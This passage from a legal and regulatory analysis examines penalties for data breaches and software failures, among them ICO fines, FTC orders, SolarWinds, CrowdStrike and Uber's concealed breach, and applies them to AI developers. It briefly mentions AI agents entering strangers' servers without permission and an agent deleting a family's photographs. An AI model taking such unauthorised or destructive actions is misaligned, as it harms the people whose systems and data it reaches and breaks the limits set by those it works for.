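| Case against Facebook or Meta | Needed an earlier order? | Amount |
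|---|---|---|
| FTC consent order, 2012 | No | $0 |
| FTC penalty, 2019 | Yes | $5 billion |
| Texas settlement, 2024 | No | $1.4 billion |
| Settlement with nearly every state, August 2026 | No | $17 billion |
| New Mexico judgment, October 2026 | No | $25 billion, with an appeal planned |

Texas accused Meta of capturing the geometry of people's faces from photographs without their consent. Meta's $17 billion settlement is less comparable with a data breach than that case, because it mainly concerned claims that Meta's apps are addictive to children. It also covered alleged violations of the children's privacy law (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion*).

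New Mexico's case against Meta was partly about Cambridge Analytica, for which Facebook had already paid the FTC. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that in September 2026 jurors found 26 wilful lies about privacy, hate speech and other subjects. They counted 43,899,720 violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000, so the maximum was about $219 billion. The judge cut this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. If each lie had counted as one violation, the maximum would have been $130,000. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that interest adds 15% a year until Meta pays.

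Meta's chief legal officer called the suit an attempt to tax speech and said the company was confident of winning its appeal (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026). Legal experts cited in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) said Meta has a strong basis for a reduction. Until the appeal ends, a forecaster should treat the $25 billion as provisional. Even a 90% cut would leave $2.5 billion, half of the $5 billion the FTC collected for the whole country.

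European regulators can also fine a company without an earlier order. Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises Meta for the EU, fined it €1.2 billion in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. In December 2024 it fined Meta €251 million over an ordinary breach, in which attackers used a software flaw to get into about 29 million accounts. The breach happened in 2018, six years before the fine.

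### The price of a first order

With the FTC, a firm's history affects the size of a penalty more than the harm does. Facebook paid nothing in 2012 and $5 billion in 2019, partly for conduct that the FTC had already challenged the first time. Few firms pay that much for a second failure. Google paid $22.5 million for its second, and Twitter, under an FTC order since 2011, paid $150 million in 2022 for targeting ads with phone numbers that people had given for security.

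An order that costs nothing when a firm signs it still has an expected cost, because the firm may later be penalized for breaking it. Suppose, with invented odds, that a developer has a 20% chance of breaking its order over 20 years in a way the FTC discovers, that half of such violations end in a penalty, and that the average penalty is $100 million. The order then adds 0.2 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $10 million, to the firm's expected penalties. A developer that runs agents millions of times a day might face a much higher chance than 20%. If the FTC's 2026 inquiries into AI firms end in consent orders without payment, the important terms will be the prohibitions and how precisely they are worded, because these determine which later incidents the agency can penalize.

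## British Airways, Marriott and Capita, whose final fines fell far below those first announced

Unlike the FTC, the ICO can fine a firm for a security failure without an earlier order. Its maximum fine, 4% of turnover, came to £489 million for British Airways. In July 2019 the ICO announced that it intended to fine the airline £183 million. Fifteen months later it set the fine at £20 million.

Under British law, the fine first announced is a proposal, which the ICO can lower. Before fining a firm, the ICO must send it a notice of intent and consider its reply. The ICO must issue the fine within six months of the notice, unless the firm agrees to an extension.

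### British Airways

In June 2018 an intruder logged in to British Airways' network with the password of a worker at Swissport, a cargo contractor. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020), the password alone was enough because British Airways had not required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The intruder broke out of the applications meant for Swissport and found an administrator's password in an unencrypted file. The intruder also found payment card details that a test feature had been recording by mistake since 2015. In August the intruder altered the airline's website so that it sent copies of customers' card details to a lookalike address, BAways.com. The copying continued for 15 days, until an outsider warned the airline. British Airways stopped it within 90 minutes and told the ICO the next day.

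The intruder may have accessed the data of about 430,000 people. The ICO found British Airways negligent and rejected its argument that the failings had harmed nobody. The airline did not admit liability.

The £183 million was about 1.5% of the airline's turnover, according to the law firm Orrick's *Exemplary and Record-Breaking* (2020). The ICO had calculated it using an unpublished internal guide that set fines by bands of turnover. British Airways objected that the guide was unlawful and that turnover had no meaningful relationship to the wrongdoing. In December 2019 the ICO agreed to stop relying on the guide but maintained that turnover was still relevant, because the same fine could not deter both a small business and a company with billions in revenue.

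The ICO then recalculated the fine, starting at £30 million for the seriousness of the failure. It took off 20% because the airline had acted quickly, warned its customers and offered to reimburse their losses. That left £24 million, which the ICO cut to £20 million because of the Covid-19 pandemic.

The pandemic therefore explains only £4 million of the £163 million reduction, and the airline's good conduct explains £6 million. The other £153 million, or 94% of the reduction, came when the ICO stopped using its turnover bands. The ICO listed the factors behind the new £30 million figure but did not show how it calculated it, and denied that it had started from the earlier figure. This was one of its first major decisions under the GDPR, and it probably did not want to defend an unpublished method on appeal.

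### Marriott

When Marriott bought Starwood, a rival hotel group, in 2016, an intruder had already been inside Starwood's guest database for two years. Marriott did not discover the intrusion until September 2018. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, puts the worldwide total at 339 million customer records in *Marriott fined £18.4m by ICO for breach involving 339m customer records* (2020), though some may have been duplicates. About 30 million of the records concerned people in Europe, including seven million in the UK, and some included unencrypted passport numbers. *Marriott penalty notice* (2020), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, lists security failures including poor monitoring of databases and of accounts with special privileges.

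In July 2019 the ICO proposed fining Marriott £99.2 million, but the final fine, in October 2020, was £18.4 million. The ICO counted only the failures from May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, to September 2018. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Information Commissioner fines Marriott International Inc. £18.4 million*, the ICO started at £28 million, took off 20% for Marriott's response to the breach, which left £22.4 million, and then subtracted £4 million for the pandemic.

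Verdict, a technology news site, attributed Marriott's lower fine to the company's improvements and the economic effects of Covid-19. Those two reasons account for less than £10 million of the £81 million reduction. The law firm Stephenson Harwood (2020) observed that the ICO had avoided explaining the rest. Marriott said it would not appeal but did not admit liability.

The number of people affected seems to have had little influence on either fine. The ICO started at almost the same amount for both companies, although the number of European records Marriott lost was about 70 times the number of customers affected at British Airways. The final fines were about £47 per person affected for British Airways and 61p per European record for Marriott. Stolen card details are easier to misuse than most hotel records, which justifies some of that difference, but hardly a ratio of 76 to 1.

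Besides the British fine, Marriott faced a group claim from guests, and Bird & Bird expected the ICO's findings of fault to help the claimants. In October 2024, four years after the fine, Marriott also settled with American authorities over the Starwood breach and two smaller ones. Its settlement with the FTC required a security programme but no payment, as is usual for a first violation. In a separate settlement, it agreed to pay 49 states and the District of Columbia $52 million, which was about £40 million and more than twice the British fine. A forecast based only on the ICO would have missed this larger sum.

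### How the ICO calculates a fine

In March 2024 the ICO replaced the policy behind the British Airways and Marriott fines with guidance that includes a formula. For a large firm, ICO's *Step 3* gives it as

starting point = turnover × ceiling percentage × seriousness

The ICO judges seriousness from the nature and length of the failure, the harm, the kind of data, and whether the firm was negligent or acted deliberately. According to JD Supra's *UK ICO Unveils New Fine Calculation*, the fine then starts at up to 10% of the ceiling for a less serious failure, 10% to 20% for a moderately serious one, and 20% to 100% for a highly serious one. If a firm's turnover is too small for a percentage-based ceiling to apply, the ICO starts from the fixed maximum of £17.5 million and adjusts it for the firm's size.

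The ICO next raises the figure for aggravating factors or lowers it for mitigating ones. It then considers whether the result is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and can change it by any amount. If the firm settles, the ICO may grant a further discount.

The ceiling percentage depends on whether the firm is a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. The GDPR contains two overlapping security duties. One applies only to controllers and has a ceiling of 4%. The other applies to both controllers and processors and has a ceiling of 2%, or £8.7 million if that is higher. British Airways and Capita both argued that the 2% ceiling should apply to controllers too, because the two duties are nearly the same. The ICO rejected this argument both times, because the law sets a separate ceiling for each duty and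 applies the higher one when a firm breaks both. In Capita's case, it added that controllers bear the main responsibility for security.

### The Capita fine in full

Capita is a British outsourcing company that runs pension schemes and public services for other organisations. In March 2023 one of its employees unknowingly downloaded a malicious file. Capita's systems raised an urgent alert within ten minutes. Staff were supposed to respond within an hour, but they took 58 hours to isolate the computer. By then the intruder had gained administrator access and could move through the network. The intruder later copied nearly a terabyte of data on 6.66 million people, including some criminal records, and locked Capita's staff out of their systems.

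Capita had not separated its most powerful accounts from ordinary ones. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), this weakness had been flagged at least three times. The team that handled alerts was understaffed and had been missing its targets for at least six months.

The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) to Capita shows almost every step in calculating the fines. The ICO fined two companies in the group. Capita plc, the parent, was the controller of data on about 214,000 of the people affected. Capita Pension Solutions was the processor of data on 5.7 million. The ICO based both calculations on the group's 2024 turnover of £2,421.6 million.

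| Stage | Capita plc | Capita Pension Solutions | Total | Share of turnover | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ceiling | £96.9m | £48.4m | £96.9m | 4.00% | 100% |
| Proposed in April 2025 | £25.0m | £20.0m | £45.0m | 1.86% | 46.5% |
| Recalculated starting point | £38.7m | £31.5m | £70.2m | 2.90% | 72.5% |
| After aggravating and mitigating factors | £32.9m | £25.2m | £58.1m | 2.40% | 60.0% |
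| After the proportionality check | £11.5m | £8.8m | £20.3m | 0.84% | 21.0% |
| After the settlement discount | £8.0m | £6.0m | £14.0m | 0.58% | 14.5% |

The two ceilings do not add up, because the law caps the combined fine for linked failures at the higher one.

The ICO rated both failures as highly serious. It started the fines at 40% of the maximum for the parent and 65% for the pensions company, which had held sensitive data on far more people. It reduced both figures by 20% because Capita had offered credit monitoring, worked with other regulators and admitted liability. In April it had proposed a reduction of only 10% for the parent. It also added 5% to the parent's fine because the parent's security decisions had affected the whole group.

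The ICO made by far the largest reduction at the proportionality check, where it took 65%, or £37.8 million, off the fine. It reasoned that it was fining one group twice for essentially the same facts, that Capita's profit margins were thin, and that Capita had admitted fault. It also weighed its legal duty to consider economic growth. The guidance doesn't give any of these reasons a fixed value, so another official could have followed the same formula and reached a very different fine.

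Turnover was a poor measure of what Capita could afford. The proposed £45 million fine equalled 90% of the company's 2024 adjusted profit before tax, which was £50 million, and the final £14 million fine equalled 28%. An AI developer with high revenue and heavy losses could also argue that turnover overstates what it can afford. But the ICO rejected Capita's separate plea of financial hardship, which requires a firm to show that the fine would irretrievably endanger its viability. Capita had £384 million of cash and available credit in mid-2025.

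The settlement cut Capita's fine by £6.3 million, or 31%. In return, Capita admitted the violations and gave up its right to appeal. The ICO said Capita would probably have received more credit if it had admitted liability before the notice of intent. The case ended two and a half years after the attack.

Capita argued that it was the victim of Russian criminals and had already learned its lesson. The ICO answered that a fine must also deter other firms, and cited a 2024 assessment that found Capita's security still well behind its peers'. Capita (2025) showed investors that the fine would be manageable, raising its forecast of that year's cash outflow by £14 million and leaving its medium-term targets unchanged.

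Capita's fine is probably a better guide to future ICO fines than the two from 2020. The £30 million starting point for British Airways was only 6% of the ceiling, which would put the breach among the less serious failures under the current guidance. If the ICO had started at 40% of the ceiling, as it did for Capita, the starting point would have been £196 million, slightly more than the fine the airline persuaded it to abandon. If British Airways had paid the same share of turnover as Capita, its fine would have been about £71 million.

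### Fines on suppliers

Capita Pension Solutions held pension records on behalf of more than 600 organisations, and the breach affected 325 of them. It had promised its clients to protect the data. Under the GDPR, a supplier like this has its own duty to keep data secure, in addition to its clients' duty.

Earlier in 2025, the ICO had fined another supplier, Advanced Computer Software, which provides IT services to the National Health Service and other organisations. In 2022 hackers got in through a customer account that lacked a second proof of identity, took data on about 79,000 people and disrupted the health service's telephone advice line. The ICO proposed a fine of £6.09 million and settled for £3.07 million. The fine was the first on a processor under the UK GDPR, and the second largest of the year in the law firm Slaughter and May's list (2026).

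Suppliers can still expect to pay less than controllers for a similar failure. Capita Pension Solutions paid about £1 for each person whose data it lost, while its parent paid about £37, although the same security measures had failed at both. The parent's higher maximum fine explains only part of the difference. As with Marriott, the fine did not rise in proportion to the number of people affected.

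The distinction applies to AI agents that handle personal data. If a bank uses a developer's agent on customer records, and the developer handles those records only on the bank's instructions, the developer would ordinarily be a processor with a 2% ceiling. If the developer also used the records for its own purposes, such as training a model, it would be a controller for that use and face the 4% ceiling. The ICO could also fine the bank if the bank's precautions were inadequate.

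### LastPass and the revenue of a parent group

LastPass sells a password manager, which stores customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. It had let senior employees open work accounts on their own devices and link their personal and work accounts under one master password. In 2022 an intruder broke into an engineer's personal device and used what they found there to steal a backup database with data on 1.6 million British customers. The passwords in the customers' vaults stayed encrypted.

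The ICO proposed fining LastPass about £2.70 million in May 2025 and imposed £1.23 million that November. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), this was about 8.5% of the British company's turnover of £14.4 million, more than twice the 4% used to set the ceiling. The fine was lawful because the ICO based the ceiling on the turnover of the whole group. LastPass belonged to a holding company that also owned GoTo, a larger software business. The ICO presumes that a parent controls a subsidiary if it owns all or nearly all of it, and LastPass did not persuade the ICO otherwise.

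The ICO blacked out the group's turnover in the published notice, but the percentages it left visible allow an estimate. It rated the failure as less serious, started at 5% of the maximum fine, which is 4% of turnover, and took off 30% as disproportionate. The fine was therefore 0.14% of the group's turnover (4% × 5% × 70%), which implies a turnover of about £877 million. If the ICO had considered the British company alone, it would have applied the same 5% and 70% to the fixed maximum of £17.5 million and reached £612,500, before a further reduction for the company's size, so counting the parent at least doubled the fine.

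As a share of its group's turnover, LastPass paid slightly less than the 0.16% of turnover that British Airways paid. Its fine looks far harsher when measured against the turnover of the British company alone, at 8.5%. British Airways also belonged to a larger group, but the ICO measured its fine against the airline's turnover alone. The fixed maximum of £17.5 million exceeded the British LastPass company's yearly revenue, so only the ICO's adjustment for size protects a small independent firm with similar revenue from a ruinous fine.

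In *Recent ICO Data Breach Enforcement* (2026), the law firm Skadden warned investment companies that their own revenue can count in this way. The same would be true of a large technology company that owns an AI developer outright, but ordinarily not of a minority investor, because the presumption of control depends on owning nearly all the voting shares.

Skadden also noted that the ICO no longer reduces a fine just because a firm reported a breach promptly and assigned many people to it. British Airways received a 20% reduction, partly for its quick response. LastPass received none because the ICO thought it had done no more than any firm should. Firms therefore have less to gain from disclosing an incident than they did in 2020, although the law still requires them to report serious breaches.

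### From the proposed fine to the final one

Mondaq's *Marriott International, Inc. fined £18.4m for personal data breach* gives Marriott's 2018 turnover as £15.5 billion, so the ICO could have fined it up to £620 million.

| Firm | Proposed | Final | Final as share of proposed | Final as share of turnover | Final as share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways, 2020 | £183.4m | £20.0m | 11% | 0.16% | 4.1% |
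| Marriott, 2020 | £99.2m | £18.4m | 19% | 0.12% | 3.0% |
| Advanced, 2025 | £6.09m | £3.07m | 50% | not calculated | not calculated |
| Capita, 2025 | £45.0m | £14.0m | 31% | 0.58% | 14.5% |
| LastPass, 2025 | £2.70m | £1.23m | 46% | 0.14% | 3.5% |

The median firm paid 31% of the proposed fine. The 2020 fines shrank more than those of 2025, perhaps because the ICO now has a published formula to defend and no pandemic to allow for. A firm facing a proposed ICO fine of £100 million today might expect to pay between £30 million and £50 million. That range is based on only three recent cases and assumes that the ICO imposes a fine at all. The table leaves out proposals that the ICO later dropped, each of which would count as zero.

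The legal maximum is a much worse guide, at about seven times what Capita paid and 34 times what Marriott paid. The EU's AI Act also sets maximum fines as a share of turnover, so anyone who estimates an AI developer's fine by applying the maximum percentage to its revenue is likely to get a figure that is too high by a similar factor.

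## SolarWinds and CrowdStrike, where the software maker was the source of the harm

The firms in the earlier cases paid because they had lost or shared data they held. SolarWinds and CrowdStrike sold software that caused damage on other organisations' computers, as an AI agent might. Both failures disrupted thousands of organisations, yet no regulator is known to have collected a penalty from either company.

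### How an update let intruders in

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. Intruders got into the systems SolarWinds used to build Orion and added hidden code to the program. SolarWinds then digitally signed the altered program, as it did every release, and sent it out as a routine update in 2020. Customers' computers check the signature to confirm that an update comes from the vendor, and this one did, so it passed the check.

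Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, which gave the intruders a way into each of their networks. The intruders exploited roughly 100 companies and nine American federal agencies. The attack became known as Sunburst, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC SolarWinds Case Mostly Dismissed by SDNY Court* (2024) describes the culprits as hackers believed to have been backed by the Russian state. Unlike Equifax, which had left a system unpatched, the customers exposed in Sunburst were those who installed their updates promptly.

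### The SEC's suit against SolarWinds

No federal law required SolarWinds to sell secure software. The SEC could sue because SolarWinds was a listed company and owed duties to its investors. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had overstated the company's security before the attack and played down the attack afterwards.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the SEC also argued that the defendants would have broken the law even if Sunburst had never happened. A company can mislead investors about its security whether or not a hacker ever exploits the weakness. A company that frankly tells investors its software is insecure does not commit securities fraud, however much its customers suffer.

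In another claim, the SEC tried to treat the poor security itself as an offence. Listed companies must keep "internal accounting controls", which among other things ensure that only authorised people can access the company's assets. The SEC argued that software and networks are assets, so weak passwords and loosely controlled remote access broke the rule. *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement*, by Paul, Weiss, a law firm that filed a brief supporting dismissal, notes that the SEC had never before brought an accounting controls claim over cybersecurity failings. If the SEC had won, it could have penalised any listed company for poor security without finding a misleading statement.

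Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the argument on July 18, 2024. He held that accounting controls cannot reasonably include "cybersecurity controls such as its password and VPN protocols" (quoted in Mondaq's *Partial Motion to Dismiss Granted in SolarWinds*). He limited the term to controls that keep a company's financial information accurate and complete. The SEC's reading, he said, would also have let it regulate the padlocks on a company's storage sheds. Debevoise's *Internal Accounting Controls Claim Rejected in SolarWinds Case* (2024) explains that this was the first ruling by any federal court on the theory. The ruling does not bind other judges, but the SEC has no contrary decision to cite.

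*Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge also dismissed the claims that the company's securities filings were false and that its disclosure procedures had failed. He let the SEC continue only with fraud claims over a security statement SolarWinds had posted on its website before the attack. The statement described strong passwords and tight limits on access, which the SEC said SolarWinds did not have. The FTC had made much the same complaint about Equifax's privacy policy.

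### Four customers that paid

Three months after the ruling, four companies that had been victims of the hackers agreed to pay the SEC. The amounts come from Security Magazine's *4 organizations charged with misleading cyber disclosures* and the reasons from Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*.

| Company | Penalty | The SEC's objection |
|---|---|---|
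| Unisys | $4 million | Described hacking as a hypothetical risk when it knew of an actual intrusion |
| Avaya | $1 million | Disclosed an intrusion but left out important details |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Kept a generic warning about hacking after it knew of an actual intrusion |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | Disclosed an intrusion but left out important details |

The four companies paid just under $7 million in total and neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC accused them only of negligence, which is easier to prove than intent. It also charged Unisys with poor disclosure procedures, a type of claim Judge Engelmayer had just dismissed against SolarWinds.

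Four victims paid penalties, although the company whose software had let the hackers in did not. The SEC penalized the victims for what they told their own investors, and their customers' losses had no bearing on it. They also chose to settle, which doesn't show that the SEC would have won in court. For a company of Unisys's size, paying $4 million may well cost less than two years of litigation. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, thought the agency should not have brought the cases. According to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*, they objected that it was making rules through enforcement and relying on details that did not matter to investors.

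Both were still commissioners when the SEC dropped the SolarWinds case. In July 2025 the parties told the court they had reached a settlement in principle, subject to a vote by the commissioners. In November the SEC instead dropped the whole case, and it cannot sue again over the same conduct. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the filing does not explain what had changed. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that the agency was exercising its discretion and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The weakness of the remaining claims and the SEC's change of leadership in 2025 are both plausible reasons. A forecaster should allow for changes of leadership, because an agency's priorities can shift between the incident and the end of the case.

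SolarWinds' chief executive said the dismissal supported the company's position that its team had "acted with integrity throughout". American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that security chiefs had feared a different outcome would turn honest internal risk assessments into evidence against the people who wrote them. They might then have stopped recording weaknesses.

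In 2022 SolarWinds agreed to pay $26 million to settle with shareholders who had sued over the fall in its share price. None of that money went to the organisations that the hackers had broken into.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that works deep inside a computer's operating system to catch malicious software. On July 19, 2024, the company sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed Windows computers running Falcon. No hacker was involved. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that 8.5 million computers crashed. They belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and many other organisations.

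Parametrix, which insures businesses against technology outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had lost $5.4 billion. The estimate comes from a model rather than audited losses, and it omits smaller firms and the rest of the world. Delta Air Lines alone put its loss at $500 million. The airline cancelled about 7,000 flights, and the disruption affected 1.3 million customers, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* (2026).

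CrowdStrike's own costs were far smaller. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts, records outage expenses of $60.1 million in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year, after insurance. Another $18.1 million in the three months to April 2026 brought the total to $196 million, less than 4% of the Parametrix estimate. That total excludes the concessions CrowdStrike gave customers to keep their business, which seem to have worked, since its revenue in those three months was 26% higher than a year earlier.

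### Who sued, and what came of it

| Who acted | Against whom | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | CrowdStrike | Dismissed in January 2026; no appeal |
| Shareholders, on the company's behalf | CrowdStrike's directors and officers | Dismissed in March and April 2026 |
| Airline passengers | CrowdStrike | Dismissed in June 2025; upheld in May 2026 |
| Delta | CrowdStrike | Partly dismissed in May 2025; the rest continuing in spring 2026 |
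| US Department of Transportation | Delta | Closed without a penalty |
| Airline passengers | Delta | Judge revived some claims in January 2026 |
| US Department of Justice | CrowdStrike | Closed by September 2026 |
| SEC | CrowdStrike | Requested information; no outcome announced |

No regulator is known to have penalized CrowdStrike over the outage. The Department of Transportation investigated Delta, a CrowdStrike customer, because other airlines had recovered faster. The Justice Department investigated CrowdStrike's sales, including a $32 million deal for software that the IRS never received, according to Bloomberg News' *Justice Department closes investigation of CrowdStrike deals* (2026). CrowdStrike told investors that the Justice Department and the SEC had also asked about the outage.

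The shareholders, led by New York State's comptroller, accused CrowdStrike of concealing how poorly it tested its software. A&O Shearman's *Western District Of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cybersecurity Company* (2026) reports that the judge thought two of the company's statements might have been misleading. He still dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not alleged facts strongly suggesting an intent to deceive. Like the SEC's suit against SolarWinds, this one depended on what the company had said about its software, and bad testing alone was not enough to sustain it.

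The passengers lost for a reason specific to air travel. According to CrowdStrike (2025), the court found their claims barred by the Airline Deregulation Act, which stops states from regulating airline services. The appeals court affirmed the dismissal without giving reasons (Fifth Circuit, 2026). People harmed by a failure at a hospital or a bank would not face that obstacle, so their chances are better than the passengers' defeat suggests.

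Delta's suit has gone furthest. The airline sued in a Georgia state court in October 2024, alleging that CrowdStrike had "cut corners" and released the update without testing it properly. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed the length of Delta's disruption on its outdated systems and its refusal of help. That argument affects how much of the $500 million loss can be attributed to CrowdStrike, but has little bearing on whether CrowdStrike was careless. Accounts of the judge's ruling in May 2025 conflict. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) says that Delta can pursue much of its suit, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says that the judge threw out its most serious allegations and left a much narrower case. Delta kept its claim of gross negligence, which matters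 most for the amount it can recover. At the end of April 2026, the two sides were still exchanging evidence.

### Why software makers seldom pay their customers

Business software contracts normally limit what the maker can owe, often to an amount tied to the software's price. They also usually exclude consequential losses, such as the profit an airline loses when its computers fail. CrowdStrike asked a federal court to hold that it owes Delta only what their agreement provides, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reported that CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability at less than $10 million. That is at most 2% of the loss Delta claims.

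Such a cap weakens the incentive to take precautions. Suppose, with invented odds, that testing each update on a few computers first would cut the yearly chance of an outage like this from 2% to 1%. Counting Delta's losses alone, this would prevent 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million, of expected harm a year. With the cap, it would save CrowdStrike only 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000, a year in expected payments to Delta. The risk of losing customers adds to CrowdStrike's incentive, but most customers stayed after this outage.

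Delta could recover more than the cap in its contract by proving gross negligence, which in Georgia means a failure to take even slight care. Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse gross negligence. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta contends that CrowdStrike barely tested the update and sent it to everyone at once instead of in stages. If a jury finds that this was gross negligence, the claim could be worth many times the cap, but if it finds only ordinary negligence, the cap would probably apply.

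The contract does not bind outsiders, but American courts generally do not let people recover purely economic loss in negligence, meaning lost money without any injury to a person or damage to property. A patient injured when a faulty update stops a hospital's equipment can sue the maker, but an airport café that loses a day's customers because flights are grounded ordinarily cannot. Judges adopted the rule because one mistake can cause financial losses for an almost unlimited number of people, and because businesses can protect themselves by contract or insurance. For example, seven of United Airlines' insurers paid their shares of its outage losses, and the airline is suing an eighth for $5 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

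Most software failures make people lose money or time but injure nobody, so the economic loss rule excludes much of the harm. Exceptions vary by state, and one applies when the defendant has broken a duty that exists apart from any contract. Plaintiffs who rely on it must identify such a duty, and American law has no general duty to make software secure. It does have duties for particular industries and kinds of data. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but after LabMD its orders must be specific. The SEC's accounting theory would have created something close to a general duty for listed companies.

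Laws against computer trespass do impose a duty independent of contract, and Delta sued under Georgia's. ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage* reports that CrowdStrike claimed its subscription agreement gave it permission to access and update Delta's systems, but the judge found Delta's allegations of unauthorised access sufficient to proceed.

An AI developer whose agent entered a stranger's servers, as in the 2026 incidents, could not use that defence, because the stranger gave no permission and agreed to no cap on damages. On these points the developer is more exposed than CrowdStrike. It could still argue, as under the federal anti-hacking statute, that nobody at the company intended the intrusion. A bank that buys an agent and is harmed by its mistakes is in Delta's position, and the contract will probably determine most of what it can recover.

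### Two European laws that change the position

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. A person harmed by software will have to prove that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. The maker can be liable for a bad update or for failing to supply a security update, and licence terms cannot exclude that liability.

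However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. A family whose photographs an agent deletes could claim the cost of recovering them. Delta could not have claimed anything, and neither could a company whose servers an agent had entered. The directive therefore removes the contractual barrier for consumers but not for businesses' economic losses.

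The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to the general security duty that American law lacks. From December 11, 2027, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU must design them to be secure, fix vulnerabilities and distribute updates safely. The last requirement is relevant to Sunburst, which spread through software updates. Since September 11, 2026, makers have also had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Regulators should therefore learn of more incidents, and detection is the first stage in calculating an expected penalty.

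The maximum fine under the Act is €15 million or 2.5% of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. In early 2026 CrowdStrike was earning revenue at a rate of about $5.5 billion a year, which would make its maximum fine about $139 million. If a regulator imposed the same share of the maximum as the ICO did with Capita, CrowdStrike would be fined about $20 million, a tenth of what the outage has already cost it.

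Whether the Act applies to an AI agent may depend on how the developer supplies it. An agent that customers install on their own computers is a product under the Act, together with any online service it needs in order to work. The Act generally doesn't cover an agent that customers use only through a website, even if the underlying model is the same.

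## Uber and Cruise, penalised for what they hid

Authorities penalized Uber, the ride-hailing company, and Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, mainly for hiding serious failures. American law has no general duty to make software secure, which helped SolarWinds and CrowdStrike avoid regulators' penalties, but it does require firms to report certain incidents and to tell investigators the truth. Those duties are easier to enforce because a few dates and documents can prove that a firm kept quiet, whereas experts can disagree about whether its security was reasonable.

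### Uber's payment to the hackers

In May 2014 an intruder found a key to Uber's cloud storage in code that one of its engineers had posted publicly, and used it to copy data on more than 100,000 people, according to the FTC. The agency opened an investigation. Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who joined Uber as chief security officer in 2015, supervised the company's answers to the FTC and testified under oath about Uber's security on November 4, 2016. Ten days later hackers emailed him to say they had broken in.

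The hackers had used passwords exposed in other companies' breaches to get into Uber's private code repository. There they found a key that let them copy unencrypted records on about 57 million riders and drivers, including the licence numbers of some 600,000 American drivers.

Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outside researchers who report security flaws responsibly. The law firm Mintz's *Failure to Signal* (2018) notes that the hackers had demanded ten times the programme's maximum reward. In return for the money, they signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Sullivan, then Uber's chief security officer, told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*. Because Uber kept quiet, the hackers remained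 free and went on to break into another company, Lynda.com, and try to ransom its data.

In August 2017 Uber agreed to a proposed settlement with the FTC over the 2014 breach without mentioning the second one. Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that autumn. Sullivan told him that the hackers had not downloaded any data, according to the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Sullivan's appeal, *USA v. Sullivan* (2025). When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan. Uber announced the second breach on November 21, 2017, 372 days after the hackers' email.

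### What the silence cost Uber

In September 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million to all 50 states and the District of Columbia. *AG Healey Leads Multistate Coalition in Reaching $148 Million Settlement With Uber* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2018) says the settlement addressed Uber's "failure to promptly report" the breach. *AG Racine Reaches $148 Million Nationwide Settlement Over Uber Data Breach* (D.C. Attorney General's Office) describes it as a settlement for hiding a breach.

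Equifax paid the states $175 million, or $1.19 for each person affected. Uber paid them $5.78 for each of the 25.6 million American names and email addresses the hackers took, or about $247 per driver, counting only those whose licence numbers were taken. Equifax's hackers stole Social Security numbers, which are at least as useful to a thief, so Uber's higher rate probably reflects its failure to disclose the breach more than the data stolen. The comparison isn't exact, because the states were also settling over Uber's security, which they required it to improve.

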